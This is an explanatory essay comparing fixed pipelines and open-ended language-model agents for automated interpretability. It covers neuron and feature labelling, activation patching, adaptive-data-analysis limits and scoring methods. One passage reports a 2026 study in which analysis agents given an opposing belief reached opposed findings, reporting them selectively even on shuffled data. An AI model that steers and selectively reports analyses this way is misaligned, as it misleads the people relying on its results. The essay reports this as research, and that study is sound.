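# Fixed pipelines and open-ended agents in automated interpretability

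## What is being automated, and how the two designs differ

Automated interpretability uses software, and increasingly language models, to work out what the parts of a neural network do. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, which studies the mechanisms by which a trained network turns an input into an output. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design only the training process. The mechanisms emerge during training, so researchers have to find them afterwards. At first they did this by hand, picking a part of a network, looking at which inputs activated it, guessing what it did and designing experiments to test the guess.

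Researchers now automate interpretability work in two main ways. In a fixed pipeline, people write down the experiments, or a rule that selects them, before seeing any results. In an open-ended agent, a language model reads each result and picks the next experiment.

### Neurons, features, heads and circuits

The smallest working unit of a network is the neuron, which takes in numbers from other units and outputs one number, called its activation. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and every neuron produces a new activation at each token. A researcher can run thousands of passages through the model and find the ones where a given neuron was most active. These top-activating examples are the usual starting point for a description of the neuron.

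An unlabelled warning light on a car's dashboard poses the same sort of puzzle. If it comes on during cold mornings, it could be a frost warning or a tyre-pressure warning, since tyre pressure drops in the cold. A list of the mornings when it came on can't show which it is, but you can find out by letting some air out of a tyre on a warm afternoon and seeing whether the light comes on.

Single neurons are hard to describe because many of them respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Anthropic's *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* (2024) attributes this to each concept involving many neurons and each neuron taking part in many concepts. Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead, an add-on network trained to re-express a layer's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Anthropic compares neurons to letters and features to words.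 One feature in its Claude 3 Sonnet model was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese and Russian, and on a picture of it. Like a neuron, a feature has an activation at every token, so the same methods of description apply to both. Researchers do not agree that features are real units of the network's computation, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) challenges the premise that SAEs learn meaningful features.

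Attention heads and MLP layers are larger components of the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. An MLP layer is a block of neurons that works on one token at a time. An attention head moves information between tokens. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes which tokens a head draws on from what information it writes back into the model's running calculation. A "previous-token head", for instance, draws on the token just before the current one.

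A circuit is the set of model components, and the connections between them, that carries out a particular task. For example, *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) uses the prompt "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the language model GPT-2 Small continues with 18 or a higher number. In the circuit for this task, early components respond to the "17" and later ones raise the odds of larger numbers. After finding a circuit's components, researchers still have to explain what each one does and how they work together. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that benchmarks have mostly covered finding circuits, not explaining them.

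*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) lists safety assessments, bias detection and model editing as possible uses for descriptions of all these parts. A model's answers may not reveal whether it relies on a biased shortcut or engages in deception, and OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) presents looking inside the model as a way to find out. Developers have begun to try this on their own products. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) lists SAE features among its "practical tools for investigating model behavior".

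Language models have too many neurons and features for people to inspect one by one. The version of GPT-2 that OpenAI labelled has 307,200 neurons, and it is a very small model by present standards. Anthropic extracted millions of features from a single layer of Claude 3 Sonnet.

### Changing an activation to see what it does

An activation shows that a component responded to something, but not how that response affected the output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops, which could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter or counting sentences. A full description covers both the cause of the activation and its effect, and researchers have to intervene in the network to learn the effect.

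In ablation, the cruder method, researchers set a component's activation to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and see what the model can no longer do. In activation patching, they replace the activation with the one the component has on another input. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, a researcher runs the model on "the capital of Italy is" and saves one component's activation. The researcher then runs the model on "the capital of France is", using the saved activation in place of the component's own. If the answer shifts from Paris towards Rome, the component carries information about which country the prompt names.

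The experiment cannot detect what a component contributes equally to both prompts. Both answers are cities, so patching a component that contributes "the answer is a city" makes no difference. What the experiment can discover therefore depends on the second prompt, which someone has to choose. The replacement values also matter. Conmy and colleagues prefer values from another input, and cite the argument that zeros and averages push a model too far from the states it actually enters.

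### The steps of an investigation

Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into decomposing the network, describing its components and validating the descriptions, with a return to an earlier step whenever a description fails. A comparison of designs needs a finer division. Here it is with the dashboard light:

1. Choose a target: this light.
2. Gather evidence: note when it comes on.
3. Propose a hypothesis: it warns of frost.
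4. Design a test: let air out of a tyre on a warm day.
5. Run the test.
6. Judge the result: the light came on, so it does not need frost.
7. Continue or stop: check the other tyres, or leave it there.
8. Write the explanation: "low tyre pressure".

Some of these steps are easy to write down as a procedure, but others have proved hard to specify. Sharkey and colleagues describe the usual sequence for circuit research. Researchers define a task, represent the model as a graph of components and search for the components that matter to the task. They then work out what each of those components does, a stage Sharkey and colleagues call "less formulaic". Researchers go by intuition, build custom experiments for each hypothesis and repeat until they are satisfied. Published papers rarely show this process, only the final description, so anyone who wants to turn the process into a fixed procedure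 has few worked examples to copy.

Judging a result can also take more than a yes or no. EleutherAI, a research group that works on automatic labelling, treats an explanation as a classifier that should pick out most of the text that activates a feature and little of the text that does not. In its example, a feature is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, while "stop after don't" is too narrow. The next experiment should test ways to narrow the first label or widen the second, so its design depends on how somebody judged the previous result.

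### Who chooses the next test

A fixed pipeline works through a list of tests that people wrote in advance. The standard example is the explain-simulate-score method from Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), the paper behind OpenAI's announcement. One model writes a label from top-activating examples, another predicts activations from the label, and a program compares the predictions with the real values. Language models do most of the work but don't determine which stage comes next. The simplest version is a single-pass baseline, in which a model gets a preset batch of results and must produce an explanation in one attempt.

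A rule-driven search adjusts based on its results, following a rule that people wrote in advance. ACDC, the circuit-finding algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, tests one connection at a time by removing it, and leaves it out if the removal changes the model's output by less than a preset threshold. Each later test runs on the connections that remain.

In an open agent loop, a language model with tools chooses which experiments to run. An early example is MAIA, an agent for image models. According to Atkinson and Feucht's *Automated Interpretability* (2024), MAIA proposes inputs, examines the resulting activations, and proposes new experiments based on the results. The agent that Haklay and colleagues built for circuit components works in rounds. In each round, it analyses the previous results, proposes three to five hypotheses that could explain them, and requests the next experiments with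 a reason for each. The run ends when the agent returns a final hypothesis and requests no more experiments.

All three designs can loop, so repetition does not distinguish them. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which models and tools follow "predefined code paths", from agents, which direct their own process. One of the workflows it lists has one model call draft a response and another criticise it, repeatedly. However many rounds it runs, the next step is always a draft or a critique. ACDC also follows a fixed procedure, but with many more steps. GPT-2 Small has about 32,000 connections at the level of detail that Conmy and colleagues study, so a run can involve thousands of tests, but ACDC's programmers decided beforehand what follows from each possible outcome. An agent chooses for itself which experiment to run next, even if it stops after two.

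A language model is also a program, and its choices follow from its weights as strictly as ACDC's follow from a threshold. But nobody set those weights with this experiment in mind, and people can't inspect them to find out which tests the model will leave out, as they can with a written rule.

Real systems often mix the designs. OpenAI describes an optional extra stage in its pipeline, in which GPT-4 generates possible counterexamples to a label and then revises the label based on how the neuron activates on them. GPT-4 chooses the inputs, but people have fixed the kind of test and its place in the sequence. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) has the opposite arrangement. It chooses which specialised subagent to call, and each subagent then runs its own pipeline. It makes more sense to ask how much freedom the model has at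 each step than to classify a whole system as a pipeline or an agent.

### One invented feature, three designs

In an invented example, an SAE feature is active on nouns for television ("television", "TV", "telly"), wherever they appear in a sentence. Its twenty top-activating passages in the dataset all happen to contain the word "on", as in "a film on television" or "on TV tonight". The activation peaks on the noun, so checking individual tokens rules out "on" by itself as the label. It doesn't rule out "the phrase *on television*", which fits the twenty passages as well as the true description does. Similar labels exist for real features. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features, lists one feature of the small model Pythia-70M under the automatic label "mentions of television" and another as the presence of the word "on".

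A fixed pipeline gives the passages to a model, which writes the label "the phrase *on television*". The pipeline then tests the label on a preset mixture of strongly activating passages and random ones. The wrong label passes because the strongly activating passages again contain "on" and the random ones do not mention television. Every stage works as intended, but the mixture has no sentence like "the television fell off the shelf". If the designers had required the pipeline to test every label on passages that use its key words in other contexts, it would have caught the error.

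Now suppose a rule: take each word that occurs in more than half of the top passages, delete it, measure the activation again, and remove the word from the label if the activation falls by less than a fifth. The rule removes "on" because deleting it changes the activation little, and keeps "television" because deleting it stops the feature from activating. Nobody had to foresee that "on" was a false clue. But the rule can only delete words, not insert new ones such as "radio" or "laptop screen", so it cannot show whether the feature responds to televisions or to screens in general.

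An agent starts from the same twenty passages. In a good run, it notices the recurring "on", writes down both hypotheses and composes two test sentences, "the television fell off the shelf" and "she left her keys on the table". The feature activates on the first but not the second. The agent then tries "radio", "laptop screen" and "telly", finds that only "telly" activates the feature, and settles on the label "nouns for television". In a bad run, the agent accepts the first label that fits, writes three more sentences containing "on television", gets three high activations and stops. The open-ended design lets the agent run the test that separates the two hypotheses, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

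Anthropic warns that agents bring higher costs and the potential for compounding errors, while workflows offer predictability on well-defined tasks. It advises developers to add complexity only when it demonstrably improves the outcome. In interpretability, a few extra model calls per feature add up to millions of calls per layer. The explanations also become harder to compare, because two runs on the same feature may rest on different experiments. Letting the model choose what to do is therefore justified only at those steps, between choosing a target and writing the explanation, where a model that reads the results finds something a list or a rule would have missed.

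## What choosing the next test can gain and cost in principle

Suppose a neuron activates on every whole number from some cut-point upwards, and the cut-point could be any whole number from 1 to 1,024. Running the model on the number *k* shows whether the cut-point is at or below *k*. A researcher who sees each result before choosing the next test can start with 512. If the neuron activates, the cut-point is between 1 and 512. Otherwise, it is between 513 and 1,024. The researcher can keep halving the remaining range in this way and find the cut-point in ten tests.

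A researcher who has to write all the questions beforehand needs 1,023 of them, one for each number below 1,024. Cuts at 700 and 701 give the same answer to every question except "at or below 700?", so without that question the researcher cannot tell them apart. The same is true of every other pair of neighbouring cuts.

If the researcher could also test whether the cut belongs to any given set of numbers, ten questions written in advance would identify it. The candidates can be relabeled 0 to 1,023 and each label written in binary as ten zeros and ones, with one question for each digit ("is the first digit a 1?"). Nine questions would be too few under either design, because nine yes/no answers have only 512 combinations. So the value of choosing each question after the last answer depends on which tests are available. With this neuron, the researcher can't test an arbitrary set by feeding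 the model a single number.

### Between ten questions and a thousand

The gap between 10 and 1,023 is the widest possible for yes/no questions. Canonne and Gur (2017), in *An Adaptivity Hierarchy Theorem for Property Testing*, cite the general limit that a preset list of 2^*q* − 1 questions can always replace *q* questions chosen one at a time. *Testing of Index-Invariant Properties in the Huge Object Model* (2022) proves this by counting the possible questions. There is one opening question, two possible second questions (one for each answer), four possible third questions, and so on, and the preset list includes them all. The list is longer when answers can take more than two values. If each of ten answers could take five levels, the corresponding limit would be 5^10, or nearly ten million. Canonne and Gur also point to problems where seeing earlier answers before choosing the next question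 does not reduce the number of questions needed.

Checking the results just once, between two batches of questions, can bring most of the saving. In the cut-point example, a researcher could first ask about 32, 64, 96 and so on up to 992. Those 31 questions narrow the cut to a block of 32 numbers, and another 31 inside the block find it, for a total of 62.

In other problems, losing even one look at the results can greatly increase the number of questions needed. Canonne and Gur build such a problem from a long list in which each entry gives the position of another entry. The task is to follow these positions for *k* jumps and say whether the last number is even. Someone who may look at the results *k* times needs roughly *k* questions, but with only *k* − 1 looks, the number of questions grows in proportion to the length of the list. Tracing an output back through a network, from each component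 to whichever one feeds it, seems closer to this problem than to the cut-point problem.

The number of questions also doesn't determine how long they take, because preset questions can run in parallel. Canonne and Gur give this as a reason to prefer preset questions when each experiment takes hours. If each test takes one hour and there are enough machines, the step-by-step search for the cut takes ten hours, the two-batch search takes two hours, and the full list of 1,023 tests takes one hour.

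All these figures assume reliable answers. If each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, a ten-question search has only a 60% chance of avoiding any error, and one early error sends it permanently into the wrong half. *Active Learning* (2020), an overview of methods in which a learning program picks which examples get labelled, warns that binary search works poorly with even slight noise. Better methods can handle noise, but they save less. According to *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025), exponential savings usually appear only with fairly simple hypotheses and favourable noise. A neuron's activation on a fixed input hardly varies, but a sentence that an agent writes to test one idea may accidentally test another, which has the same effect as a wrong answer.

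The kind of question asked can matter more than the order in which questions are asked. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (2016) compares asking for the answer on a chosen input with asking for an input on which a hypothesis fails. If a unit is active only on one short stretch of a long line, someone who tests one point at a time may miss the stretch repeatedly, however carefully they choose the points. Asking for a counterexample to "this unit is never active" gives them a point in the stretch on the first try. In interpretability, searching a dataset for top-activating examples serves much the same purpose, and that search is a fixed procedure.

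### When the evidence always contains both

Sometimes the available evidence cannot settle the question at all. Suppose every passage that activates a feature has both property A and property B, and every passage that leaves it inactive has neither. At least four descriptions fit, and they differ only on inputs that the evidence does not include:

| The feature responds to | A and B present | Neither | Only A | Only B |
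|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | active | inactive | active | inactive |
| B | active | inactive | inactive | active |
| A and B together | active | inactive | inactive | inactive |
| either A or B | active | inactive | active | active |

This evidence is confounded, as it was for the television feature whose top passages all contained "on". A million more passages of the first two kinds would not rule out any of the four descriptions, but two new inputs, one with only A and one with only B, show which row of the table is correct.

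Statisticians face the same difficulty with data they cannot create. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) discuss a study that linked men's upper-body strength, measured by arm circumference, to their views on redistributing wealth. They suspected that arm size was a proxy for age. In the two samples of college students, the coefficient for arm size disappeared when age was added to the analysis. This check was possible only because students of the same age had different arm sizes. Otherwise, no analysis of those students could have separated the two variables.

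Neither of the two inputs in the table depends on the result of the other, so a fixed pipeline can include both if its designer foresaw that A and B might occur together. The designer can also plan for the contrast in general terms, by adding a stage that instructs a model to list what the top passages have in common and to write one input without each item. Nobody can list in advance every coincidence that might turn up in the evidence for millions of features, so a person or a model has to read the passages first. This is an argument for letting a model write the test inputs, but since one reading may be enough, it is a much weaker argument for letting the model run an open loop.

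### Forking paths

Choosing a test after seeing the data makes its significance result less reliable. A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed, and researchers conventionally accept a result if that figure is below 5%. The calculation assumes they would have run the same test whatever the data looked like.

Suppose a researcher can choose from twenty independent comparisons, none of which reflects a real effect. The researcher looks at the data, sees which difference stands out, thinks of a sensible reason for it and tests only that one. That single test has a 64% chance of coming out significant. Gelman and Loken call this the garden of forking paths. They distinguish it from "fishing", in which someone runs many tests and reports the best. In the garden of forking paths, the researcher runs one test in good faith,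 and each choice seems like the only reasonable one given the data, though different data would have made a different choice seem just as reasonable.

They describe how Nosek, Spies and Motyl caught the problem in their own work. The three psychologists had found a large, significant relationship between political attitudes and perceptual judgement. Before publishing, they chose the analysis in advance and collected a large new sample. They estimated that the new study had a better than 99% chance of detecting the effect, but the result was not significant (p = 0.59).

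Even so, Gelman and Loken do not want every analysis fixed in advance. They say they could never have formulated their own most important hypotheses before looking at the data. Where new data are easy to get, they suggest exploring freely and then running a second study with a preset protocol. An agent would suit the exploration, and a pipeline would suit the second study.

Language-model agents can take forking paths too. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had agents analyse survey data on whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent received a short statement of belief on one side of the debate and an instruction to analyse the data rigorously. It then fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, using earlier results to choose the next ones. The two camps' results were nearly identical in the first round and diverged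 from then on. Selective reporting at the end widened the gap. When the researchers shuffled the data so that immigration had no connection with attitudes, the camps still reported opposing effects, with a gap two-fifths as large as on the real data. An interpretability agent's own first hypothesis could have a similar influence, although such an agent would not normally start with an assigned belief.

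### How many questions a sample can answer

Computer scientists have calculated how quickly a dataset stops giving reliable answers when each question depends on earlier answers. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) started this field, called adaptive data analysis. In its setting, an analyst has *n* random samples from a population and asks *k* questions about population averages, such as "in what share of all passages does this feature activate on a noun for television?" Every answer must be within a margin α of the truth, with high probability.

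*Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) gives the counts for preset questions, plain averages and averages with added noise. The newest bound, in the last row below, comes from *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) and nearly matches the best possible for unrestricted data. The figures leave out constants and, for adaptive questions, logarithmic factors.

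| Questions | Method of answering | Samples needed for *k* questions | Questions that *n* samples can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preset | Plain averages | log(*k*)/α² | exponentially many in α²*n* |
| Adaptive | Plain averages, same sample | *k*/α² | α²*n* |
| Adaptive | New block of samples each time | *k*/α² | α²*n* |
| Adaptive | Averages plus calibrated noise | √*k*/α² | α⁴*n*² |
| Adaptive | Gribelyuk and colleagues' method | √*k*/α + 1/α² | α²*n*², once *n* is well above 1/α² |

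For a fixed margin of error, the number of preset questions that *n* samples can answer grows exponentially with *n*. If the questions are adaptive, meaning each can depend on earlier answers, the number grows roughly in proportion to *n* with plain averages and to *n*² with carefully randomised answers. With 10,000 passages and a margin of five percentage points, a standard bound guarantees answers within the margin for more than 10²⁰ preset questions at 95% confidence. For adaptive questions answered with plain averages, the guarantee covers only on the order of 25.

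*Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) confirms that *n*² is the ceiling in general, and that a method can exceed it only under extra assumptions. For instance, exponentially many adaptive questions are possible if the set of possible data points is small enough relative to the sample, but the known methods for this are computationally inefficient.

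*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates with an experiment how plain averages fail. The researchers generated 10,000 attributes of pure noise and attached random yes/no labels, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new data. They used half of the 20,000 records for training and set aside the other half, the holdout, for testing. The simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the labels in the same direction in both halves, combined the 500 strongest into a classifier, and tested it on the same holdout. The reported accuracy was over 63%, because the classifier combined 500 tiny accidental correlations that were selected partly for matching the holdout.

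Their remedy, Thresholdout, compares a result on the training data with the same result on the holdout. If the two are close, it only confirms the training result, and if they differ, it returns the holdout result with random noise added. The analyst then learns too little about chance patterns in the holdout to exploit them. In the noise experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result.

The number of times the analyst looks at the answers also matters. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) defines a case between preset and fully adaptive questions. The analyst asks questions in *r* batches and can use earlier answers only when choosing the next batch. A method in Dwork and colleagues' 2014 paper handles this case with about *r* log(*k*)/α² samples. A pipeline with one revision stage has two batches, so it needs only about twice the data of a fully preset one. This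 is easiest to see when each batch gets its own share of the samples.

### Fresh data, and what carries over to interpretability

Once an agent has settled on a label, a researcher can still get a valid score by testing the label on newly drawn passages, because nothing in the earlier search could have depended on them. About 740 passages are enough to estimate any score between 0 and 1 to within 0.05 at 95% confidence, however many labels the agent tried beforehand. The guarantee holds for only one use, because if the agent revises the label after seeing the score, or uses the score to pick the best of several refined explanations, those passages have become part of the search.

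Drawing new passages from the same dataset does not remove confounding, because A and B will very probably appear together again. A sound final check therefore needs both independent samples and inputs that distinguish between the competing descriptions.

The theorems concern abstract questions and random samples, so applying them to interpretability is an inference. The statistical limits also cover the worst possible analyst, one who sets out to exploit the sample, and an ordinary agent may do far less damage. Some adaptive experiments don't reuse data at all. When an agent writes a new sentence and measures the activation, it learns a fact about that sentence, whatever its reason for choosing it. The agent can go wrong if it generalises from a handful of sentences it picked to suit its hypothesis, or scores one label after another on the same passages. Dwork and colleagues worry about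 fresh data largely because collecting it is expensive, but a researcher studying a language model can usually get more by running new text through it, except for features that activate on very rare text.

The gains are just as uncertain. An agent can find the cut-point in ten questions only if each question halves the remaining range. An agent that asks about 1, then 2, then 3, until it sees an activation, also sees every answer before choosing the next question, but it needs about 512 questions on average. Theory gives an upper limit on what free choice could achieve, but it cannot show whether current agents choose their tests well.

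## Labelling neurons and features with a fixed pipeline

A labelling pipeline runs the same tests on every neuron, so it doesn't have to choose good ones for each. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, an early example for image models. For each neuron, MILAN takes the images that activate the neuron most and masks everything outside the regions where the activation is high. As *CoSy* (2024) explains, it then picks the description with the highest mutual information with those regions, which is roughly the one that fits them much better than it fits image regions in general. For a set of dog noses, it would pick "dog noses" over "objects", which is also correct but describes almost everything else too.

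According to *DeViL* (2023), MILAN learned to write such descriptions from a training set of over 50,000 human descriptions of image regions, based on the top 15 images for each neuron. *CoSy* notes that MILAN is limited by its dependence on this hand-labelled dataset and is less capable on tasks outside it. A year after MILAN, GPT-4 could label the neurons of a language model without a purpose-built training set.

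### Explain, simulate, score

OpenAI's 2023 method starts by running text through GPT-2 XL and recording every neuron's activation at every token. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) reran OpenAI's code with different prompts in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*. They describe the text as 60,000 random excerpts from the training data, each 64 tokens long. For each neuron, the program keeps the five excerpts with the highest activations. Atkinson and Feucht instead give the figures as 50,000 texts and the top 20. The explainer, GPT-4, receives these excerpts as a list with one token and its activation on each line, and writes a short label.

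A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, gets the label and some new excerpts without their activations. It estimates the activation at each token, either by writing out the values one at a time or by estimating them all at once. The all-at-once version reads the estimates from the probabilities that the simulator assigns to possible values. It is several times cheaper, but many commercial providers don't give users access to those probabilities, so Lee and colleagues had to use a GPT-3.5 model as the simulator.

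A program then calculates the correlation between the real and simulated activations. Neurons activate rarely, so a few random excerpts might contain no activations to predict. OpenAI's usual score therefore uses five excerpts that activate the neuron strongly and five random ones.

Suppose the television feature from the earlier example has the label "the abbreviation *TV* and, more weakly, equipment for it". On six tokens from an advertisement, the result might be:

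| | buy | cheap | TV | or | telly | aerial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Simulated activation | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The correlation is calculated from the difference between each value and its row's average (2.33 and 2). Multiplying the two rows of differences token by token and adding up the products gives 52. Squaring the differences and adding them up within each row gives 67.3 and 80. The score is 52/√(67.3 × 80), or about 0.71.

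The predictions from the label missed one of the two real activations and included one that didn't happen. A broader label, "televisions and equipment for them", might lead to the predictions 0, 0, 8, 0, 6, 7, which catch both real activations but add a strong false one, for a score of 0.72. The first label needs to be broader and the second narrower, but the two scores alone don't show this.

Correlation also ignores scale, so simulated values of 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and 0.2 would get the same 0.71 as the ones in the table. Adding 58 tokens to the end of the excerpt on which the real and simulated activations were both zero would raise the score to 0.78, even though the label and the two mistakes would be unchanged.

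OpenAI also developed a stricter test, ablation scoring, which Atkinson and Feucht describe. While GPT-2 runs, the program replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measures how much the model's predictions of the next token change. It compares this with the change from replacing every activation with the neuron's average:

score = 1 − (change with simulated values) / (change with the average)

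A score of 1 means the simulated values work as well as the real ones, and 0 means they work no better than a constant. This score takes a lot of computing power to calculate, so OpenAI mostly used the correlation, which it found to be a reasonable substitute.

### The first scores

GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons, and OpenAI published a label and a score for every neuron. The vast majority of labels scored poorly, and the average in layer 10 was 0.147. About 1,700 labels, or 0.6%, scored at least 0.8, which OpenAI took to mean that the label accounted for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour. OpenAI described most of these high-scoring neurons as not very interesting. Scores were lower in later layers and in larger models, and they rose only slowly as the explainer became more capable.

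The low scores are partly due to the neurons themselves. In another experiment, OpenAI looked for weighted combinations of neurons that would be easier to label. It started with a random combination, had the models label it and simulate its activations, adjusted the weights to fit the simulation better, and repeated. The average score in layer 10 rose to 0.718. This procedure changes the combination to suit the explanation, so 0.718 isn't a fair estimate for combinations that the network itself uses. But it shows that the explainer and simulator could do much better when the target had a simple description.

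OpenAI also raised scores with the revision stage, in which GPT-4 tests its own label on possible counterexamples and then rewrites the label. So even this early pipeline had a second batch of tests that could depend on the first.

Revising a label only helps if the counterexamples are hard enough. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) use a similarity measure to find sentences that are close to the ones that activate a feature but do not activate it. They report that these sentences are better at exposing labels that are too broad.

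### Checking the best labels

A label can be half wrong and still get a perfect simulation score. Huang, Geiger and colleagues show this in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* with an imaginary neuron that activates only on "2000" but is labelled "year 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about every "2001", but the ten scoring excerpts probably won't include one. If "2001" appears in 1% of the corpus, the five random excerpts have only a 5% chance of including it.

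Huang and colleagues then checked 300 real labels, drawn at random from those that scored at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each into a sentence. The researchers also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron, whether or not it fitted the label. Only 64% of the text that fitted a label activated the neuron (precision), and only 50% of the text that activated a neuron fitted its label (recall). One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on a sentence about a music class every Wednesday, but not on "Thursday" in another sentence.

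This test is stricter than OpenAI's claim about the labels, because it counts any activation above zero, while the labels describe what activates a neuron most strongly. Some of the missing recall may come from weak activations that were not shown to the explainer. The low precision is harder to explain this way, since more than a third of the text that should have activated the neuron did not activate it at all. Among the 300 labels, those with higher simulation scores were no more accurate (a correlation of −0.1), but the scores were all between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range could hide a relationship.

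The second part of the study tested whether the neurons affected the output as their labels suggested. For example, GPT-2 completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron represents the year, setting its activation to the value it has for 2000 should change the answer to 2001. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron had the predicted effect.

They also replaced the activations of whole groups of neurons, in tasks such as converting miles to kilometres, choosing a verb's tense and naming a country's capital. They ranked the neurons in a layer by how well their GPT-4 labels matched the relevant concept, and compared the top-ranked neurons with randomly chosen ones. On most tasks, the two groups had about the same effect, and only the labels for numbers did better than chance. A third group, chosen because its activations closely tracked the concept in the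 test sentences, had a much larger effect than either. This group had the advantage of being chosen using the test sentences, but its effect shows that the layer contained relevant neurons that the labels did not identify.

Vague wording made the labels harder to test. More than 30% of them contained the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues ask, for example, whether "pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food or only pizza toppings. Neuronpedia, which still offers a version of OpenAI's method, changed its prompt in May 2025 to tell the explainer to leave out such phrases.

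### Cheaper scores for millions of features

SAE features far outnumber GPT-2's neurons, and simulation is too expensive to run on all of them. In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that earlier methods would cost about $200,000 for 1.5 million GPT-2 features, while its own pipeline would cost $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) describe the full method in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. A program runs 10 million tokens of web text through the model and records the features' activations. For each feature, Llama 3.1 70B writes a label from 40 activating passages of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens between double angle brackets and their activations listed underneath. A scorer model then uses the label to sort new passages, 100 on which the feature is active (ten from each tenth of its range of activations)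 and 100 on which it is inactive.

Because an SAE feature is inactive on nearly every token, most of a simulation score comes down to whether the simulator picked the right tokens. Paulo and colleagues replace the prediction of exact values with yes/no questions:

- **Detection** shows the scorer five passages at a time and asks which of them activate the feature.
- **Fuzzing** marks some tokens in each passage and asks whether the marks are in the right place. In the wrong examples, the marks are on tokens that don't activate the feature.
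- **Surprisal** measures whether the label helps a language model predict the activating passages more than the others.
- **Embedding** uses a small model to turn the label and passages into vectors, and checks whether the activating passages lie closer to the label.

The researchers also had people rate how well 81 labels matched 700 passages in total. The costs below are for 100,000 features at 100 passages each, with Llama 70B used for every step except embedding.

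| Score | Cost | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Simulation | $3,600 (all at once) or $18,700 (token by token) | 0.60 |
| Surprisal | not given | 0.34 |
| Embedding | $50 | 0.32 |

Fuzzing scores match human judgments somewhat more closely than simulation scores do, and fuzzing costs at most a fifth as much. In the main tests, a typical label scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, while random labels scored 0.51 on both.

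Detection and fuzzing can give very different results for the same label. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature labelled as verbs that link a subject to additional information. The label scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The scorer could tell that "is" fitted the label when the word was marked in a sentence, but it could not tell from unmarked sentences which ones the feature would respond to, because nearly every sentence has a verb like that. The label described the right tokens but not enough of their context. Comparing two scores whose weaknesses are known therefore gives more guidance on how to fix a label than a single correlation does.

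Neither score is a strong test of precision. The inactive passages come from random text, which will rarely contain the word in the label, so "the word *stop*" and "*stop* after *don't*" would both pass. Paulo and colleagues suggest using passages that activate similar features instead. In an earlier version of the pipeline, EleutherAI found that the fuzzing scorer "utterly fails" to spot wrongly marked examples. When EleutherAI asked a model to write new text from the labels, a significant fraction of labels produced no sentences that activated the feature.

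Paulo and colleagues released Delphi, a software library that lets other researchers run the collection, labelling and scoring stages on their own SAEs. They also published labels for several sets of features from Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B through Neuronpedia.

### One sampling rule for every feature

Paulo and colleagues found that labels scored better on average when they were based on passages from the whole range of activation strengths, rather than only the strongest. For one feature, the strongest passages led to a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Passages from the whole range showed that the feature also responded to "buff" and "Buffy", and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93.

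For another feature, the strongest passages produced the better label. From them, the explainer correctly identified descriptions of food and leftovers, and its label scored 0.89. From the wider sample, it wrote a vague label about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54. Whichever rule the designers choose, some features will get a worse label than the other rule would have given them.

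A pipeline can reduce this problem without an agent by writing several labels and keeping the one that scores best. The research organisation Transluce did this for neurons in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, choosing labels by their simulation scores. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, found that 90% of the selected labels passed their test of what activates a neuron, compared with 86% of labels written in one attempt. The winning label then needs to be scored again on fresh passages.

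### Describing what a feature does to the output

Some features are hard to interpret from the inputs that activate them. In one example from EleutherAI, a feature was active on a mixture of function words and punctuation marks, in which Llama found no pattern. But the feature made tokens such as "her", "she" and "herself" more likely to come next. Given a list of those tokens, Llama could describe the feature as promoting female pronouns.

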